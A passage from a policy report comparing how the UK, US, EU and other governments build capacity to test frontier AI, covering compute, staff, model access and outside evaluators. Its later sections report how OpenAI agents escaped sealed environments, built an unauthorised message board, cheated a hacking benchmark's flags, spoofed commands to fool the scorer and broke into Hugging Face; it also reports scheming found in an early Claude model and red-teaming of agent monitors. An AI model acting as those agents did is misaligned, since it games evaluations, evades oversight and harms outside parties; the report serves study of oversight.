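The best-documented gains are changes that companies made to their own systems. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says that government testers built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, and that it redesigned its safeguards in response. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) credits UK AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. These accounts are fairly believable because, although companies like to appear cooperative, admitting to a serious hole in their safeguards makes them look bad.

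AISI also says that its privileged access lets it support companies' safety-related decisions. On the same page, it names no decision that changed as a result. The claim may well be true, since much of this work is confidential, but outsiders cannot check it.

The effects on British policy are harder to trace. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. The changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and AISI would help develop ways to contain rogue agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget later that month included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents.

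AISI's July accident was an incident of this kind, but OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed worse ones, and an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website. Ministers would probably have acted after those incidents even without AISI. AISI's contribution may have been to supply people who could say what the new unit should look for.

The UK still has no law aimed at the developers of frontier models, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said Narayan's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater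 safeguards*. After three years of testing, ministers know far more about frontier models but have about as much legal power over the companies as before. More test results wouldn't settle the disagreement about how much regulation is desirable.

The most direct attempt to influence a minister came on 29 November 2026, when AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham then committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in November 2027. AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

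The timing makes it impossible to be sure that this was AISI's greatest success. On 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, the work and pensions ministry announced that a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). One commentator in The Week's round-up thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to move him. A warning from the government's own testers is presumably harder to dismiss than one from a campaign group, but an attack on a ministry is difficult to ignore regardless of who gives the warning.

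Britain has also gained from simply using the models. Civil servants at the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, and then fixed them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This required only access to good models and people who could use them.

### Was it the chips, the access or the people?

The table divides AISI's work by what it required. The entries are judgements based on how AISI and others describe each project.

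| Work | Company's permission | Chips under AISI's control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing GPT-6 Astra before release | Essential | Not needed to run the model |
| Hacking exercises with filters off | Essential for closed models | Not needed for closed models |
| Research-sabotage tests | Needed for the early Opus 4.5 and to read models' full reasoning | Not needed to run the models |
| Sandbagging contest | Not needed | Needed, but rented ones would do |
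| Filtering data for protein models | Not needed | Needed, but rented ones would do |

The findings that most clearly affected companies depended on access to models, which the companies or the US government can withdraw. In September 2026 AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and Isambard-AI could not replace that access. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

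Access would have achieved much less without skilled staff. Anyone with an account could have run the free software that Souly and colleagues started with, but the results would have come from scenarios that the models could easily identify as artificial. Noticing and fixing that problem took expertise. Expertise was not enough to prevent the July accident, when AISI had the right knowledge but left the tests unmonitored.

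Testing closed models uses a great deal of compute, most of which belongs to the developers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the October Budget included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. That upper figure is more than the government's extra money for AISI. The credits and access let public scientists work with the best models, but also make them dependent on two of the companies whose models they may have to criticise.

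Britain has so far learned little about training at the frontier. AISI's published work up to late October 2026 includes no project that required training a frontier-scale model. A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, due in late 2026 according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The project should give the country more engineers who have trained a large model, but they will work for the firms. AISI will benefit only if it can involve its own staff in the project or hire some of the firms' engineers.

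## How have the United States, the European Union and others built capacity?

Britain gave a single institute its model testers, its agreements with AI companies and priority access to a supercomputer. The United States has much larger public computers and is home to most of the leading AI companies, but its main model testers work in a small office with little say in decisions. The European Union passed a law first and then had to find people who could enforce it. Several other governments have spent far more on chips for researchers and start-ups than on testing models.

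### CAISI's people, money and access

CAISI, the American testing centre that became CAISSI in October 2026, is part of NIST, the agency that tested facial recognition systems in 2019. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on getting models to do what people intend. But AISI has more than three times as many staff, which suggests CAISI has a few dozen.

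Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and AISI differ because CAISI's money comes from two sources. According to a letter from U.S. House members (2026), Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI gets $10 million. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so it can spend about $15 million a year. AISI's budget is roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million from Congress and six times the $15 million total.

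The administration and Congress have both discussed giving CAISI more money. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Transformer reports that lawmakers tried to get closer to that sum in June, but a House rule capped the amount the bill could authorise at $20 million.

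CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies. However, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's own role is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

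### How CAISI measures Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published work is on Chinese models, which NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, shows what a small government team can add to a company's own figures. DeepSeek's results put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were two months old, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

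The difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. They included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, has never been public, and only a few outsiders have seen the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 set.

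| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model scored 1 point higher than Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics test and 5 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Training on the public questions could explain part of the difference between these results, but probably not all of it, because the model also did poorly on hacking exercises drawn from a public website. However, CAISI estimated that score from a sample.

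To turn nine tests into one ranking, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It works like this:

1. Treat each model as a student with an ability *θ*, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*.
2. Assume that the chance of success is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.
3. Find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of five subjects equal weight.
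4. Rescale the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time. An official can understand that without knowing the tests, but a single score hides differences between skills. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model, released in June, was about level overall with an American model from six months earlier, and about level in hacking with one from four months earlier.

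A weakness of the DeepSeek report is that CAISI capped the hacking exercises at a million tokens, by a weighted count. In the AISI team's reanalysis of 71 hacking exercises, models were still improving at 50 million tokens. If DeepSeek's model makes better or worse use of extra tokens than American models, the eight-month figure is wrong for an attacker with a large budget.

CAISI did this without a public supercomputer. It downloaded the weights of both Chinese models and ran them on Nvidia chips that it rented in the cloud. For GLM-5.2, it then checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's results. It also found that maths scores fell by 5 to 10% without an answer format that the developer recommended, so a tester who did not use it would have overstated the American lead. For the comparison with American models, CAISI depended on Anthropic and OpenAI to supply versions of Mythos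 Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower the models' hacking scores.

A small team can also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights downloadable by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before 27 July. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Officials therefore had a few days to warn such companies before anybody could download the model.

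### Does anyone have to listen to CAISI?

No law obliges companies or other parts of the government to act on CAISI's findings. This mattered in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested the blocked model a few days before it went offline. Its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests had little influence on it. CAISI also played little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

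One outlet reconstructed these events, partly from anonymous sources. If its account is right, the government already had people with hands-on experience of the model, but the decision-makers hardly used them.

CAISI is also easy to interfere with. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that it had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results. It noted that the president's June executive order assigns work on frontier AI to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

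If there was an order to stop publishing, it did not take full effect at once, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having stopped publishing research. This is slightly too strong, because NIST's list of publications that month included a guide to handling incidents during training and testing. The guide was listed under the centre's new name, so it must date from October or later. The list had no assessment of a model newer than Kimi K3.

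Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the centre will get more attention and money. The White House has few experts who could check the work. Its science office had the equivalent of 24 full-time staff in 2025 and an annual budget of $8.0 million to cover every field of science, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026).

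Two bills in Congress would write CAISI into law, making it harder to abolish. The House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Senate bill would also make it easier for the government to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Under either bill, companies could still ignore the centre's findings.

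Money and staff seem to matter too. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI thanked both UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, for finding flaws. UK AISI said at the time that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Transformer reported that the 2026 safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several flaws found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but AISI, the larger team, has the better public record.

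### America's largest public computers

The Department of Energy's national laboratories own far more powerful machines than CAISI's testers have. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 chips that can train AI models. If those chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, as assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, it could do a GPT-4-scale training run in about two weeks and a Grok 4-scale run in about eleven months. In October 2025 the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine called Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At the same efficiency, it could do the Grok 4-scale run in roughly two months.

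The American government is one of the few that could plausibly train a very large model on its own hardware, but it built its supercomputers for other purposes. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and scientists in many fields compete for time on the unclassified machines.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to bring AI into that scientific work. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with the Energy Department's laboratories, companies and universities. NIST joined in August 2026 through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, rather than through CAISI. The people who test frontier models are therefore on a different project from those with the largest computers, even though NIST has a part in both.

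The laboratories can test whether an AI model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, a job hardly anyone else could do. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. The agency and the company then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Because the agency could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations, the agency supplied a list of warning signs and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the program. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had been right about 96% of the time in early tests.

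Artificial conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones. Even so, a chatbot company could not have drawn up that list of warning signs alone, and the agency contributed its knowledge of weapons rather than its computers.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. This is a rare case of a leading closed model running on a government's own machine. It shows that a company will sometimes hand over its weights if the security is good enough and the customer important enough. However, the model was intended for scientific research, and the agreement did not give the laboratory a role in judging OpenAI's releases.

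The National AI Research Resource is even further from policy, because it serves researchers and teachers, mainly at universities. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, with other agencies and with companies that donated computing time and model credits. In 2023, a task force had proposed a full version that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, more than 170 times what CAISI can spend in one year. Newer schemes also involve universities. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) describes a regional computing group that the White House announced on 8 October. These programmes may train people whom the government later hires, though that benefit would take time.

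### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the federal government's work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

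Its four leaders are senior, but none is an AI researcher. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives their backgrounds:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, studied engineering and then became a corporate lawyer and financial regulator.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a lawyer.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was Uber's chief business officer.
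- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, was a managing partner at a venture capital firm.

Kupor's office could help agencies hire engineers, and Clayton's intelligence agencies already employ many technical people. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that the Force will not be a research laboratory, and its announced work is coordination. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, led by senior legal officials, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. To find out what a new model can do, the Force will have to ask CAISI, the NSA or the company.

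### The European Union: a law in search of testers

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act of 2024. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, legal powers that CAISI lacks. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have extra duties, because the Act presumes that such models pose a "systemic risk".

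Enforcing this takes people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. The Commission planned 140 posts when it created the office in 2024, and by 2025 it reported more than 125 staff. This number is larger than CAISI's but isn't comparable, because the office's staff include lawyers, economists and people who promote AI in European industry, and AI safety is only one of its units.

The office therefore gets much of its expertise from outside, in two ways. One is by contract. In 2025 the Commission offered €9.08 million, about as much as Congress gives CAISI for a year, for technical help in six parts. Five concerned particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over a model; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

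The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Its members advise the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if they think a model poses a systemic risk. The alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate, so experts can raise a concern without first persuading a minister. But panel members have other jobs, and most would find it hard to test a model thoroughly unless the Commission or the developer arranged access.

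Europe has large public supercomputers. EuroHPC, the joint programme through which the EU and its member states buy them, helped to pay for JUPITER, which Germany inaugurated in September 2025. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. On the same assumptions as before, it could train a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. In theory, a regulator could use it to learn what developers working at that scale have to deal with.

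EuroHPC's machines are open to public bodies as well as to researchers and companies, so the AI Office could apply for time. The AI Act does not reserve any for it, whereas British policy guarantees capacity for AISI. EuroHPC's AI branches, the "AI factories", exist mainly to help start-ups and scientists. The office would not need them for most of its work, because it can require a developer to provide access to a closed model and can test an open-weight one on a few rented chips, as CAISI does.

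### Canada, India, Singapore and China

Canada gave priority to compute. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including up to C$2 billion for computing for researchers and companies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November, got C$50 million over five years, one-fortieth of the maximum for computing. Much of the institute's research goes through universities and other outside bodies.

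India's government mostly subsidises the use of privately owned chips instead of buying its own. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion that the cabinet approved in 2024. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at less than a dollar an hour each, and start-ups use them to build models in Indian languages. The country's AI safety institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners around a small hub. The subsidised chips could support a large testing programme, but subsidising start-ups does not supply the people to run one.

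In 2024 Singapore gave the role of a safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, which it had founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. The centre has far less hardware than India or the United States, but it has become useful to other governments by specialising in multilingual tests and tests of AI agents.

China's regulator has more legal power over releases than any of these bodies. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had done so. Much of the testing uses lists of questions. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and ensure that it refused at least 95% of them.

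Companies can run such a test on their own product, and officials can repeat it with an ordinary account. It suits the authorities' main concern, forbidden political content. It would do little to reveal whether a model could break into a power company's network, because a list of questions does not show what a model can do over many hours with tools. China's regulator therefore has strong powers over releases without frontier compute, but they work best on the problems that are easiest to test for.

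| Body | People | Compute | Access to models | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | A few dozen, highly skilled | Rented cloud chips | Voluntary, often with safeguards off | None over companies |
| Energy Department laboratories (US) | Many scientists, few in AI policy | Among the largest public machines | By agreement with companies | Control nuclear secrets, not releases |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 in 2025, in many roles | Can apply for EuroHPC time | Can demand it | Enforces the AI Act |
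| Canada's institute | Small, with outside researchers | Separate national programme | Voluntary | None over companies |
| India's institute | Network of universities | Separate national subsidy | Mostly open-weight models | None over companies |
| Singapore's institute | University centre | Modest | Voluntary or open-weight | None over companies |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Not public | Little needed for question lists | Registration required | Can keep a service off the market |

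Large computers and authority over AI companies mostly belong to different bodies in the table. The American laboratories have enormous computers but a narrow role in frontier policy, and Canada and India fund computing that their safety institutes do not control. The AI Office and the Chinese regulator can make demands of companies without a large machine of their own. These governments bought their computers for science and industry, and none of the bodies in the table combines a policy role with a frontier-scale machine under its control. The table therefore does not show that compute is useless to policymakers, and there is no direct evidence on how well such a combination would work.

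### Sharing the work

Governments that cannot afford a large institute can share the work with other governments. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI, the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out good practice in testing.

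The network also runs tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the comparison of token budgets mentioned earlier, came from its third joint exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. Nine members, not including the United States, tested agents in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A British team would have struggled to judge the answers in most of these languages, so a country with only a handful of testers can contribute language skills that AISI lacks despite its large budget.

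Software is even easier to share. CAISI tested Chinese models using Inspect, a free program that AISI wrote, and ran AISI's version of one of the science tests. A new institute can start with tools that an established one has already debugged, but it still needs staff who can recognize when a result looks wrong.

Access to closed models is much harder to share. Members of a network can all download the same open-weight model and compare results, but AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 even though it belonged to a network with the United States.

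## How far can analysts and outside evaluators do the work?

Governments regulate many products that they could not make. Drug regulators rarely run clinical trials. The manufacturer pays for the trial and hands over the data, and the regulator employs doctors and statisticians who can tell when the data don't support the claim. Officials could treat AI models in much the same way. They could pay contractors for information about the models, get it from non-profits or require companies to supply it. Government staff would then need to be good at assessing evidence, but they could leave running the large computers to others.

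Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, ranks powers to gather information (whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency rules) as the top priority for governments, followed by better hiring. He does not rank them this way to save money. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) argues that governments should hold off on heavy regulation but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

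### What can analysts work out from public data?

Epoch AI has never trained a frontier model, but officials and journalists rely on its estimates of how much compute the companies use. When a developer publishes enough about a model, the estimate is simple:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

The 6 comes from counting the operations for each parameter on each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

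Meta reported training Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using about 31 million hours of H100 time, which would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. The chips would have averaged 34% of their peak, which is plausible, so the two sets of figures support each other.

Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, so analysts have to start from weaker clues, such as the remark about cost that Epoch used for its ninefold range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how analysts can turn such a remark into an estimate, using illustrative figures rather than Epoch's.

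| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $3 | $2 | $1.50 |
| Chip-hours bought | 6.7 million | 20 million | 53 million |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |

None of these assumptions is unreasonable, but together they produce a twelvefold range. Epoch labels its estimates by confidence, and expects a "confident" one to be within a factor of about 3 of the truth and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30.

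Epoch estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst who counts the cooling units on a roof can estimate how much power the building could use. An H100 chip with its share of the other equipment needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, they would finish a GPT-4-scale training run in about eight days. Satellite images can't show whether the company is using the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

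### A rule that needs only arithmetic

Compute thresholds are the best example of a policy that analysts could design without frontier systems. Training compute is easy to define, a company can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to test whether a model is dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it. Thresholds remain in the EU's AI Act, at 10^25 FLOP, and in California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, at 10^26.

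The thresholds have worked fairly well for deciding whom to question, but less well for measuring risk. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model above the EU's threshold, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 such models. By then DeepSeek had also released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. R1's base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

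It isn't obvious that officials with their own frontier cluster would have set a better threshold, since people at the leading companies were also surprised by how much DeepSeek got out of its chips. The law also allows for mistakes by letting the European Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it. But to do that well, the Commission has to judge what a model can do, which requires someone to test it.

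### How METR and Apollo get inside

Two of the best-known outside evaluators are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, a group founded in London. Apollo specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer.

Analysts and outside evaluators both depend on AI companies to give them access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had given METR, Apollo and others early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model. For a review of Anthropic the same year, METR also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models,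 including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment for assessing risks, although AI companies give it free access and tokens. It reports on its updates page that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times what CAISI gets from Congress in a year. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

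Some of the outside evaluators' findings required only careful reading. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, questions and framing. A good government statistician with access to the survey could have raised the same objections.

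Other findings required hands-on testing. Over three weeks in the spring, a METR employee attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also uncovered vulnerabilities. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, which it said behaved better.

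Apollo could give that warning because it had tested an early version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is too late. By then, a company may have used the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

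### The Hugging Face investigation

The most important test of outside investigators so far followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The usual safeguards were off, and agents got out of environments that were supposed to be sealed.

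OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to METR's opening statement, as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of tokens for the analysis, by METR's estimate.

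The contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, published a summary of the findings (2026). On 8 July an agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in a storage system that other agents could reach. Within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them a cheat that worked for every task.

The agents then worried, mistakenly, that the scoring software would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their own runs to find out how the scorer reacted and pass the information to the rest. At least 96 transcripts contained "spoofed" commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another, although all the ones the investigators saw were simple trials.

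About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn more about the scorer. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The transcripts mostly showed agents trying to get a good score, which points to remedies such as better-designed training tasks. An official who knew only that AI agents had hacked a company might instead have prepared for a model that wanted to escape or do damage.

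OpenAI limited the investigation to agents' behaviour in connection with the attack, and almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. The team could not question the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

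So METR could explain what the agents did that week but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them earlier. OpenAI excluded the two months before the incident from METR's investigation, which an airline could not do after a plane crash. The public has only OpenAI's account of the earlier failure. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI admitted an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the open internet.

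The investigators also had too little time to read everything, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

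With their own compute, public investigators could have an unrelated model read the transcripts on a machine the company doesn't control. This is one of the better practical arguments for giving them some. But a few rented chips would be enough, and the company would still have to hand over the transcripts.

### A close look that the public can't check

METR had far more time at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to information about training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that, on tasks with a clear right answer, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration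 to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number too.

Analysts outside the company could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

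But the public has to take METR's word for much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

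That reason may be good, but it applies much less to a government official with a security clearance. The official would need a legal right to see the unredacted version and enough knowledge to understand it.

The access did let METR disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

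### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies had started by late November, on different terms.

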